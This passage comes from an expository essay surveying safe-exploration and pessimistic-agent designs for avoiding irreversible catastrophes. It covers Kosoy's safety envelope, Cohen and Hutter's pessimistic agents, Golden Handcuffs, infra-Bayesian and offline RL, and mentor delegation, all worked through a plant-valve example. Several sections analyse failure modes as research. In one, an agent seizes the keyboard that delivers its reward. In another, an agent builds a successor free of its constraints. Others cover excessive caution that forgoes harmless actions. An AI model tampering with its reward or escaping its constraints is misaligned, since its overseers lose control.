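Ord and colleagues then ask what the collider review would need to establish. If people would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the world's population is 6.5 billion, the chance that the review is flawed and disaster follows must be below about 1.5 × 10^−7. Even if the review has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15 per cent. They admit that nobody really knows what value to give this last probability, but say that a figure as low as 0.15 per cent needs its own argument.

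This is the weakest part of their case against the review. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the feared event likely, and under most physics we can imagine, a collider causes no disaster. But an estimate of the risk under unknown physics again has to come from something like a prior. Their formula shows that a figure such as 10^−40 can't be taken at face value, but not how large the real risk is.

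One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it. That is true for a moderate risk, but an estimate of one in a billion can hardly go lower. Another objection is that the formula forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, since there is no plausible mechanism either way, so the two risks cancel. They don't cancel for the valve, because the operator has a mechanism in mind and routine work is known to be safe.

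Independent arguments can reduce the risk that remains because any one argument might be wrong. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The black-hole case has several such arguments, and one connection between them helps. Ellis and colleagues note that a black hole loses its charge by almost the same principles that make it evaporate. If those principles were wrong, the black hole would probably keep its charge, and the Earth or the Sun could stop it.

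More often, connected arguments fail together. Two calculations that use the same mistaken theory count as little more than one, and the same may be true of two reviews by the same people. Mangano helped write both the detailed study of black holes and the review that relied on it. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk and another try to demonstrate a danger.

### Expanding the safe region

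The small test is useful because 1 per cent is a safe opening in both worlds. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar idea, *bounded exploration*, using the example of a small drone. Far above the ground, the drone can try almost anything, because a person or a trusted policy has time to rescue it. The designers must know beforehand where the safe region ends, but Kosoy has sketched a way for a learner to extend the region on its own, which she calls an "expanding safety envelope".

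Each world-model comes with a list of actions that it considers safe in each state. An action belongs on the list only if taking it doesn't reduce what a very patient agent can achieve in the long run. The list must also include at least one best action for every state. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It considers only actions that are on the list of every remaining world-model, and chooses among them at random. If there are none, the procedure fails.
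2. It continues until it has settled into a set of states that these actions keep it in, and learns what the actions do there.
3. It rejects the world-models that predicted something else.
4. It checks whether the remaining world-models now agree that more actions are safe. If so, it repeats the process with the longer list.

Suppose the valve has settings of 1, 10 and 100 per cent. In the first world-model, every setting is safe and the pipes stay quiet. In the second, a full opening ruins the plant, but the pipes rattle at 10 per cent. In the third, even 10 per cent ruins the plant, but the pipes rattle at 1 per cent. A setting of 1 per cent is safe in all three, so the operator tries it. If the pipes stay quiet, the third model is wrong, and 10 per cent is safe in the other two. If the pipes stay quiet at 10 per cent too, only the first model remains, and the operator can open the valve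 fully.

If the list also includes a fourth world-model, in which a full opening ruins the plant without any rattling beforehand, the operator can never reject that model and so stops at 10 per cent. Stopping there keeps the plant safe if the fourth model is true, but gives up the benefit of a full opening if it is false. If the fourth model is true but missing from the list, the operator opens the valve fully and ruins the plant.

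The procedure is therefore much more cautious than Bayes-optimal behaviour. A Bayes-optimal operator who gave the fourth model a probability of 0.5 per cent would open the valve for a reward of 0.9. The envelope would give the same result only if someone left out the fourth model and accepted the risk that it is true. Kosoy raises a version of this problem as an open question, asking how an agent can find the most probable set of world-models for which the procedure works.

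The main advantage of the envelope is that a designer can efficiently check whether the agent will run out of safe actions and which states it may settle in. By contrast, many priors with traps are unlearnable, and merely checking whether an arbitrary prior is learnable is NP-hard. Kosoy concludes more broadly that an agent should be optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty it can resolve only by risking great loss. The operator would follow this advice by trying the small openings freely and treating the full one as dangerous until those tests give good reason not to.

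### Must a competent agent already know?

A capable enough agent might already have learned the links it needs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals must have learned an accurate world-model, even if nobody designed it to have one.

The proof reads this model from the agent's choices. Their running example is a maintenance robot with instructions either to repair a machine or to find an engineer. If the robot is good at its job, its choice shows which option is more likely to succeed. By asking for many such choices between carefully designed goals, an observer can estimate the probability P of any particular transition between states. The estimate P̂ satisfies

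|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the greatest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence, and δ measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best agent on every goal in the class. For a transition with a probability of one half, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0 must have a model accurate to within about 0.07. The bound tightens as n grows, so agents that can carry out longer plans need better models.

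Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. However, the agents had learned from data collected by a random policy, which doesn't avoid any action, so the experiment didn't test what an agent learns about an action missing from its data.

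The theorem assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, which rules out the disaster world. It also allows large relative errors about rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound for n = 101 and δ = 0 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. An agent could be highly competent by this standard and still have a model in which a one-in-a-thousand disaster never happens.

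Even without these limits, the theorem wouldn't guarantee knowledge of the valve. Suppose the operator is excellent at every goal it can achieve through routine work, and the valve doesn't help with any of them. The same policy is then equally good in the safe world and the disaster world, so nobody can tell which world the operator is in from its competence at these goals. Richens and colleagues use a similar argument to show that an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not learn a model. They construct such an agent that behaves optimally whatever the transition probabilities are.

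If the goals do include opening the valve and keeping the plant running, an operator that is competent at all of them must know something about the valve. But developers can't confirm that the operator is competent at those goals without letting it open the valve, unless they have a linking hypothesis from the goals they have tested to the ones they haven't.

Other versions of the theorem have the same difficulty. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that agents that adapt to many changes in their environment must have learned a model of cause and effect. Such a model could be very useful for predicting what an untried action will do. But this theorem also assumes that the agent adapts successfully, so it can't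 show that an agent will adapt when the change is an open valve.

The method may still help developers learn what an agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same questions recover that model, whether or not it is true. The developers of the plant operator could ask it to choose between hypothetical goals involving the valve, without having it pursue any of them. If it gave disaster a probability of 1 per cent and their engineers gave 20, the developers could keep the valve locked until they understood the difference.

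## Assume the worst about anything unprecedented

Safe tests can lower the operator's risk but not remove it. A pessimist leaves the valve shut because of the remaining risk. If that is a mistake, the operator can still open the valve later, but it can't undo opening it. The designers also don't have to list the possible catastrophes or even define them, because a learner that avoids everything unprecedented will avoid even the catastrophes nobody thought of.

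But complete pessimism is useless, because there is always some hypothesis in which routine work also leads to disaster. Cohen and Hutter mention tests from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. To be useful, a pessimist has to ignore some bad possibilities, or at least give them limited weight.

### The worst of the plausible worlds

The agent that Cohen and Hutter propose ranks its world-models by posterior weight. Starting with the most probable, it keeps only as many as it needs for their combined share of the weight to exceed b. The *pessimistic value* of a policy is its lowest expected value under any of the models kept, and the agent follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

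Suppose p is 0.10, so the operator assigns probability 0.90 to the safe world. With b = 0.85, that world is enough by itself. The operator disregards the disaster world, expects 0.9 from opening the valve, and opens it. With b = 0.95, the operator has to consider both worlds. The worst case is then 0 for opening the valve and 0.8 for routine work, so the operator leaves the valve shut.

This rule does not depend on the stakes. In the two-world example, the operator opens the valve whenever p is below 1 − b, however little there is to gain. With b = 0.85 and p = 0.14, it opens the valve even though the expected value is 0.774, less than the 0.8 from routine work. An "85 per cent pessimist" can therefore be more reckless than a Bayes-optimal agent, and the rule makes the operator cautious only when b is high.

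The rule also depends on how finely the agent divides its hypotheses. Suppose the safe world is split into 90 variants with a weight of 0.01 each, which differ only in what the gauges show after the valve opens. The disaster world, at 0.10, is now the most probable single model, and the operator keeps the valve shut even with b = 0.05.

The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor. It does this at random, more often when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the pessimistic value, and always when every policy has a pessimistic value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of handing over a decision goes to zero.

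### Why a pessimist respects precedent

Their main safety result is the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem. Let E be any event that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. Let w_E be the prior weight of the true world's twin, in which everything is the same until E happens and the reward is 0 from then on. The theorem then amounts to

probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E ≤ (1 − b) / w_E.

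The proof has four steps:

1. The twin is on the agent's list, and until E happens its weight is a fixed multiple of the true world's weight.
2. The true world's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so the twin's weight is too. With probability at least 1 − (1 − b)/w_E, it stays above 1 − b for as long as E hasn't happened.
3. The worlds that the agent disregards hold less than 1 − b of its belief in total. A twin with more than that can't be one of them, so the agent keeps it.
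4. In the twin, any policy that begins by causing E is worth 0, so its pessimistic value is 0. If another policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers that one. If none does, the mentor chooses the action.

If the safe world is the true one, the disaster world is its twin, with a weight of 0.10. Setting b to 0.999 then limits the risk to 1 per cent. The bound is loose here, since any b of 0.90 or more keeps the valve shut for certain. The designers never have to describe E to the agent. In Cohen and Hutter's example, "everyone is probably about to be dead", the designers only need to know roughly how much computation it would take to recognise the event.

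With high probability, the agent also assigns no benefit to causing an unprecedented event as a means to something else, because any plan that includes the event has a pessimistic value of 0 from that point on.

Applied to E, the theorem covers only an action that brings about E immediately. It can also be applied to the event of taking an action that will probably lead to E next year, but recognising such an action may take far more computation than recognising E. That computation may exceed the limits within which the agent is guaranteed to have the twin on its list.

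The theorem also leaves a gap when combined with a result about an agent whose mentor flips a fair coin at every step, earning a reward of 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Cohen and Hutter prove that, whatever the value of b, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so it outperforms its mentor. But suppose E is the event that an outside observer becomes 99 per cent sure the coin is biased. E is unlikely ever to happen if the mentor acts alone, but it is certain to happen with the agent. For a high enough b, the agent almost never takes the step that completes E, so the mentor must be the one who does. If E were a catastrophe, the agent could bring the world to the point where one more step would cause it, and a mentor who was safe when acting alone would take that step.

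The required pessimism can also be extreme. Under a simplicity prior, if the true world takes 100 bits to describe and the clause about E takes another 10, then w_E is about 2^−110. To limit the risk to 1 per cent, b must be within about 10^−35 of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first, so that the true world gains weight before the agent takes over. If that weight rises to one half, w_E is about 1/2,048, and b only needs to be within five millionths of 1.

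As a rule of thumb, Cohen and Hutter suggest that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent can act on any regularity that a reasonable observer would be 99 per cent sure of. They think people very often fail to notice and use such regularities, so the agent could outperform a human mentor. This seems plausible at 99 per cent but harder to believe at 99.9995 per cent, and Cohen and Hutter concede that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe may never become much better than a human.

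Cohen and Hutter do expect a much lower b to prevent one important failure. Suppose people in an office reward an agent by typing numbers on a keyboard. The agent may consider two hypotheses, that the reward depends on how satisfied the people are or that it depends on which keys are pressed. If it gives the second a probability of 0.9, seizing the keyboard for a reward of 1 has an expected value of about 0.9, so an agent that earns 0.8 honestly would seize it. A pessimist with b = 0.95 keeps both hypotheses and judges seizing the keyboard by the first, under which people are dissatisfied and the agent earns almost nothing. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument, and it works only if the first hypothesis is probable enough for the agent to keep.

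### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's "Golden Handcuffs" design gets a similar effect without a worst-case rule. The agent maximises expected reward. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L. Because it learns from experience to expect rewards near 1, it believes a change could bring only a small gain but a large loss.

In the valve example, the disaster world now predicts a reward of −L forever after the valve opens. Opening is worth 0.9(1 − p) − Lp, which is more than 0.8 only if

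p < 0.1 / (0.9 + L).

The tolerated risk is 1/9 when L = 0, as before. It drops to about 1 per cent when L = 9 and about 0.1 per cent when L = 99. The operator with p = 0.10 and L = 9 values opening the valve at −0.09, so leaves it shut. Unlike the rule based on b, this rule still takes account of the stakes.

Designers could get the same behaviour by compressing the real rewards into a narrow band at the top of the scale. With L = 9, the band runs from 0.9 to 1. Routine work then gets 0.98, the open valve gets 0.99, and the imagined disaster gets 0.

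At every step, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. If a mentor is partway through a turn, the mentor continues.
2. Otherwise, the agent works out the highest value it can expect from any policy. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
3. With a small probability that declines over time, the agent instead gives a randomly chosen mentor a longer turn, so that it can learn from what the mentor does.
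4. In all other cases, the agent takes the action that is best under its own beliefs.

The agent measures novelty by *stopping complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it grows and stops at the present moment and no earlier. If the valve has just opened for the first time, the program can be as short as "stop when the valve opens". At an ordinary moment, the program may have to count, as in "stop at step 7,318,902", and the number alone takes about 23 bits. Only moments that a short program can pick out count as novel, so the agent isn't paralysed even though every step is in some sense unprecedented.

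The safety proof builds a twin world from such a program. Suppose the program that stops when the valve first opens takes 10 bits, including a fixed overhead. The agent's prior contains worlds that match its experience until this program stops and then give a reward of −L forever. Together they hold at least 1/1,024 of its belief when the valve opens. The value of opening is then at most

1 − (L + 1)/1,024,

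which is −1 when L is 2,047. The agent acts for itself only when it expects more than −1, so it never opens the valve on its own initiative. If a mentor opens the valve, the agent's own expectations drop to −1 or below, and a mentor keeps control until they recover.

In general, the agent never causes E before a mentor does if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on E. A single precedent may not be enough to satisfy the agent, either. If K(E) + C is 10 and L is about a million (2^20), the formula implies that mentors must have caused E at least 37 times before the agent does it for itself.

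Ebtekar and Cohen prove regret of order T^(2/3 + ε) after T steps, for any small positive ε. More exactly, the number of steps at which a mentor would do noticeably better than the agent grows more slowly than this, so the share of such steps shrinks to zero. The earlier paper's only performance guarantee was that the agent eventually catches up with its one mentor. Its safety bound also got worse as the true world became more complex, unlike the new bound.

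The agent grows more confident because it becomes sure that rewards won't turn negative in the near future, and discounting gives the near future most of the weight. Becoming sure that they will *never* turn negative takes much longer, and may take longer than any computable length of time. The expected number of steps at which the agent's best value is −1 or less has a fixed limit. If L is 9, γ is 0.99 and the true world has a prior weight of 2^−100, the limit is about 62,000 steps over an endless lifetime.

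Mentors' scheduled turns take up much more time. In the version the theorem covers, a turn begins with probability t^(−1/3) at step t and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, mentors are still in control about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step, about 26 per cent around the billionth, and about 4 per cent around the trillionth.

The proof also involves a tradeoff between safety and performance. One term in the bound on the agent's total shortfall is 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3). With L = 1,024, roughly what a 10-bit event requires, this term alone exceeds T until about 2.5 × 10^20 steps, and until then the bound guarantees nothing. An actual agent might do far better than its bound, but showing this would require experiments, as Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge.

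### Worst case over a set of priors

Both designs still start from a single prior. *Infra-Bayesian* agents, which grew out of Kosoy's research programme, use a set of probability distributions when they have no good grounds for choosing one. They judge each policy by its worst expected value under any distribution in the set.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains the motive with a betting game. An opponent called Omega picks one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, sees an even chance and expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega is good at predicting both the answers and Bob's guesses, so it can pick a question he will get wrong. Bob wins only if he would get both questions right, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses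 47.5 cents per bet on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers a set of probability distributions for how Omega chooses, rather than committing to one. For any bet, the set contains a distribution under which she loses on average, so she declines to play.

In the valve example, the decision depends largely on which possibilities the operator includes in the set. If it includes the safe and disaster worlds as possibilities it can't weigh against each other, the worst case for opening is 0 and it keeps the valve shut. If it believes only that p is between 0.05 and 0.15, the worst case is 0.765, at p = 0.15, and it still keeps the valve shut. But if the range is 0.05 to 0.11, the worst case is 0.801 and it opens the valve. The operator still has to choose the upper end of the range, which its data can't test any more than it could test a single value of p.

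Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version. In their main test of learning, an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world can be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm is a trap that sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. Judging by the regret figures, this happens on 1 per cent of pulls, and each run lasts 100 pulls.

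The infra-Bayesian agent uses an ordinary prior for which arm pays better, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents give the risky world a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01. The results below are for Bayesian agents that always take the action they think best:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
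| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior (0.99) | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong prior (0.01) | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior (0.01) | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Posterior sampling barely helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose catastrophe rate was still 64.5 per cent.

In the risky worlds, a regret of 9.6 equals one pull of the trapped arm. The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm seems to give higher rewards and then avoids it, because in the worst case that arm is the trap. In the safe worlds, this makes it choose the worse arm almost every time.

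The experiment shows that worst-case reasoning can protect an agent from a badly wrong prior, but the prior had to be very wrong for this to matter. Once an agent knows which arm has the higher reward, that arm gains an extra 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a Bayesian agent should avoid it if the probability of a risky world is above 4 per cent. A prior of 0.05 on a risky world would have made it cautious, even though 99 per cent of the worlds were risky. In the mostly safe setting, the Bayesian agent's average regret is only about 6.5 even with the occasional catastrophe (a rough calculation from the same figures), compared with about 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

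The infra-Bayesian agent also did well because its designers had put the trap on its list of possibilities, whereas the agents of Cohen and Hutter and of Ebtekar and Cohen have to guard against dangers that nobody has described to them. But those agents assume that the true world is on their list, and infra-Bayesianism was designed for worlds too complex for any agent to describe in full. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify part of the world and leave the rest open.

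### Learning from a fixed record

Pessimism is already common practice in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a learner has to find a good policy from a fixed dataset. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an optimistic learner overrates the actions its data cover least and, because it can't collect more data, can't discover the mistake before someone uses the policy.

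*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how the error can arise by accident. A network's estimates for untested actions may start out arbitrary. The learner searches for the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to find one whose estimate happens to be too high, and nothing in the data corrects that estimate.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty:

pessimistic value of an action = estimated reward + estimated value of what follows − penalty for uncertainty.

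The penalty is small for actions the dataset covers well and large for those it covers poorly. One version in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives it from lower confidence bounds, the low ends of the ranges the data still allow. Suppose a learner trains on the operator's log of routine work and estimates the reward for opening the valve at 0.9. Any penalty above 0.1 will make it leave the valve shut.

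Theorists can prove that this works when the data cover the states and actions that the best policy would visit, even if they leave out others. The guarantee applies in the disaster world because the best policy there is routine work, which the log covers thoroughly. In the safe world, the best policy opens the valve, and the learner isn't guaranteed to find it because the log has no examples of that action.

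Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether offline learners need the penalty. In their simplest example, the data show that one arm pays out half the time and contain nothing about a second arm. They train a group of models on the data and measure uncertainty by how much the models disagree. The models disagree about ten times as much on the second arm. With a large enough penalty, the learner always chooses the first arm, even when the second is much better. Once deployed, a Bayesian learner without the penalty briefly tries the second arm, then settles on whichever pays more. It does slightly worse than the penalized learner if the second arm is bad, and much better if that arm is good.

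On larger tasks, removing the penalty brought back overestimation. Ni and colleagues reduced it by having the learner plan further ahead in its own models, often 64 to 512 steps, which made it rely less on rough guesses about what came after. On 33 benchmark datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic ones, and it set new records on seven. It did best where the data came from poor policies, since copying those would achieve little. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also avoids pessimism, because pessimism may make learners generalise less well.

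These results are good evidence that pessimism can waste opportunities when a bad trial does little harm. They are less relevant to the valve. The Bayesian learner in the two-arm example does well because it can try the unknown arm and go back, and scores based on average reward are weak evidence about rare mistakes that nobody can undo. A penalty based on disagreement between models can also miss a real danger. If every model wrongly predicts that opening the valve changes nothing, the models agree and the penalty is zero. A penalty based on how often the action appears in the data would still apply.

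### What the guarantees leave out

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, because it averages over all computable worlds. Cohen and Hutter's agent can use a more limited list of worlds, but Cohen still calls it "definitely not tractable". Its basic planning method considers every possible history until discounting makes the remaining steps unimportant. With γ = 0.99, two actions and two possible outcomes per step, planning 459 steps ahead requires considering about 10^276 histories.

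A usable version would therefore have to be an approximation. Cohen suggests training an adversary to search for a simple world-model that fits past observations but in which the agent's plan turns out badly. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks already behave enough like a simplicity prior to be adapted. But a good approximation may not keep the safety guarantee. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) works out how accurate an approximate predictor must be to leave the agent's decisions about when to defer to a mentor unchanged. It also gives a counterexample showing that preserving these decisions is not the same as avoiding the event.

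Worst-case reasoning over sets can also be hard to compute. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a learner whose hypotheses each assign a set of possible outcome distributions to every arm. In each round, an adversary picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis, unknown to the learner, assigns to the chosen arm. They give an efficient algorithm for a case with linear rewards and constraints, with regret of about √T over T rounds compared with the best worst-case value. Several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard. Even the easy case leaves out traps, because what an arm can do never depends on earlier pulls.

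Complex catastrophes raise a problem that faster computers wouldn't solve. In the Golden Handcuffs agent, each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the guarantee requires. Up to a constant factor, a 10-bit event needs an L of about 1,000, a 100-bit event about 10^30, and a 1,000-bit event about 10^301. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of plain text, and a program that recognises the death of everyone on Earth from an agent's camera images would surely be much longer. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover such an event with any usable L.

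The agent still avoids a complicated catastrophe if the catastrophe requires a simpler event that is also unprecedented. Suppose a particular reaction could destroy a plant, but only after a valve opens that has never opened before. Recognising the whole sequence may take a long program, but recognising that the valve has opened doesn't, and an agent that never opens the valve never causes the reaction. This protection fails when the disaster consists of familiar steps in an unfamiliar combination that takes many bits to describe.

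The partial answer also makes the agent avoid every harmless opening of the valve, because pessimism doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen give the example of a result that takes better-than-human performance. If no mentor could achieve it, and a short program could recognise it, the agent won't achieve it either. They suggest more adventurous mentors, provided that someone can prove those mentors safe. That moves the original question from the agent to the mentor. (Refusing to act can also be dangerous in itself, if routine work doesn't stay safe.)

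Rohin Shah, who summarized the earlier paper for an AI alignment newsletter, doubted that a method with no knowledge of what people value could be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other techniques. Nothing published since has removed that doubt. Golden Handcuffs improves the mathematics, but its L involves the same trade-off as b, and the experiments so far either use tiny problems or don't involve irreversible harm. Pessimism makes most sense where routine work is already good and the worst outcome is ruinous, as in a power station, and much less sense in a laboratory whose purpose is to find new things.

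Ebtekar and Cohen also worry that the agent could build a successor without the same constraints. The theorem covers this unprecedented event if no mentor has done it before and a short program can recognise it. But mentors in a software company write and run programs every day, and a program that recognises the dangerous ones might be very long. The agent could then build its successor through steps that all have precedents, and a mentor who later took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the new one.

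## Let someone who knows act instead

A pessimistic operator may leave a safe valve shut permanently, because nothing in its own experience could show that opening it is safe. But the engineer who designed the plant may already know what the valve does, even without being able to write all of it down. Kosoy points out that for any task a person can do, people already have the knowledge needed to avoid its traps, and the challenge is getting it into an algorithm. Much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to formalise, so she prefers to let the learner watch a person act. Pessimistic agents fall back on a mentor when every option looks bad, whereas in Kosoy's design the agent gets its knowledge of danger from the mentor.

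### Delegating an action

In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can either take an ordinary action or delegate. When it delegates, the mentor (Kosoy says "advisor") picks an ordinary action, which affects the world exactly as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees which action the mentor picked and what happened next.

Kosoy assumes two things about how the mentor behaves in every state:

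- The mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- The mentor takes an action that is best in the long run with a probability of more than ε, a fixed number that may be small.

She calls such a mentor *ε-sane*. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert. Where no action is dangerous, a mentor who acts at random is ε-sane if ε is less than one divided by the number of actions. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would do badly, so it also has to learn when to act for itself.

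Traps no longer defeat the agent, because each of Kosoy's hypotheses describes both a world and how a sane mentor would behave in it. The safe-world and disaster-world hypotheses still predict the same result for every routine step, but they now differ on whether the mentor will ever open the valve, and the operator can observe the mentor's choice without opening the valve. Similarly, when the safe action in each of two worlds is the trap in the other, the agent can delegate once to a sane mentor and learn from the mentor's action which world it is in.

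Kosoy's algorithm is a version of posterior sampling with a safety check:

1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it. If not, the agent delegates.
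3. It updates its beliefs on the result, including the mentor's choice, and discards any hypothesis whose probability has dropped below a threshold η.

Without the threshold, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could keep the agent delegating almost indefinitely. But the threshold can also make the agent discard the true hypothesis. If the agent starts with N equally probable hypotheses, the chance of this is at most η(N − 1).

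With suitable settings, the agent's regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and with high probability the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent plans sixteen times further ahead, the bound on regret halves and the bound on delegations only doubles. Delegations stay rare because the agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so on average each delegation teaches it something. Since its initial uncertainty is limited, it eventually has no more reason to delegate.

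The theorem covers a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions. The regret bound grows slightly faster than N^1.5, and someone has to set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular γ.

### The valve with a mentor

Suppose a mentor opens a safe valve with probability 0.05 at each step and never opens a dangerous one. The operator starts at p = 0.10. If the mentor opens the valve, the operator can rule out the disaster world, because the mentor would never open the valve there.

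If the mentor does nothing unusual, that is evidence too. Each delegated step without an opening multiplies the weight of the safe world by 0.95 and leaves the weight of the disaster world alone. After 50 such steps, the probability of disaster is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95^50) ≈ 0.10 / 0.169 ≈ 59 per cent.

Three steps are enough to raise the risk to 11.5 per cent, above the break-even point of 11.1 per cent, so an operator that would have opened the valve at once should now leave it shut.

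Suppose the operator delegates until the mentor opens the valve, and gives up after 50 steps. In the safe world, the mentor has a 92 per cent chance of opening it in time. With γ = 0.99, this plan is worth about 0.872, compared with 0.81 for opening the valve immediately and 0.8 for never opening it. It also carries no risk of ruin, as long as the assumption about the mentor is true.

How strongly the mentor's inaction suggests danger depends on ε. If the mentor opened safe valves only once in a thousand steps, 50 quiet steps would raise the risk from 10 to just 10.5 per cent, and the operator would have to watch for much longer. The problem is worse if the mentor never opens any valve out of habit. An operator that wrongly expects openings 5 per cent of the time, with η set at 0.01, would discard the safe world after 133 steps and lose 0.1 per step after that.

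### Mentee

Kosoy's algorithm needs a finite list of hypotheses. Mentee, the agent proposed by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, considers every world a program can compute and asks for help when it expects to learn a lot from doing so.

Mentee has one set of beliefs about the world and another about the mentor's policy. It measures the *information gain* from a stretch of experience by how far its beliefs move. Before the mentor acts, Mentee can only estimate this gain, by averaging over what it thinks the mentor might do and what might follow. Its probability of deferring at the current step is

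sum over m = 1, 2, 3, … and k = 0, …, m − 1 of [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min(1, c × G(m, k) / m)

where G(m, k) is the gain it expected, k steps ago, from m steps under the mentor, and c is a constant that the designer chooses. The fractions in front add up to 1, so the total is never more than 1. Long stretches count as well as short ones because some lessons take many steps.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to its mentor goes to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Mentee can't keep deferring at a fixed rate, because it would gain an infinite amount of information and its prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty. Once it has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how well the mentor's policy would do, and it would switch to that policy if its own were doing worse.

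This makes Mentee's exploration as safe as its mentor, but the rest of the time Mentee maximises expected reward under its own beliefs. With p = 0.10, it would open the valve the first time it acted for itself. Watching the mentor wouldn't stop it, because Mentee treats the mentor's policy as independent of which world is real. If the mentor left the valve closed for 50 steps, Mentee would conclude that this mentor rarely opens valves, and p would still be 0.10. Mentee learns about danger only from what happens after the mentor acts, whereas Kosoy's agent learns about it from what the mentor avoids. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself by generalising badly while pursuing reward.

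They tested an approximate version of Mentee on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Dispensers at least five moves from the start had a 75 per cent chance of giving a reward of 1. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps. It collected more reward than the mentor, and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

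Those three agents had no mentor, so their failure mainly shows how much it helps to know where the traps are. Beating the mentor is more informative, though a mentor that wanders at random is easy to beat. The test also does not expose the weakness in the valve example, because Mentee's prior gave every unseen cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap. With a penalty of −30 per step, it had strong reasons to avoid unseen cells when acting for itself.

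### How often must an agent ask?

Both designs start from a prior over worlds, which is hard to compute with in a complicated environment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without one. In each round, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's payoff for the round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Its goal is to maximise the *product* of these payoffs,

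μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is the probability of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe.

Most learning theory adds up or averages payoffs, which can hide a disaster. Here a payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in one round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving every round. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds has an excellent average but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's. The aim is for both total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in real life we see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

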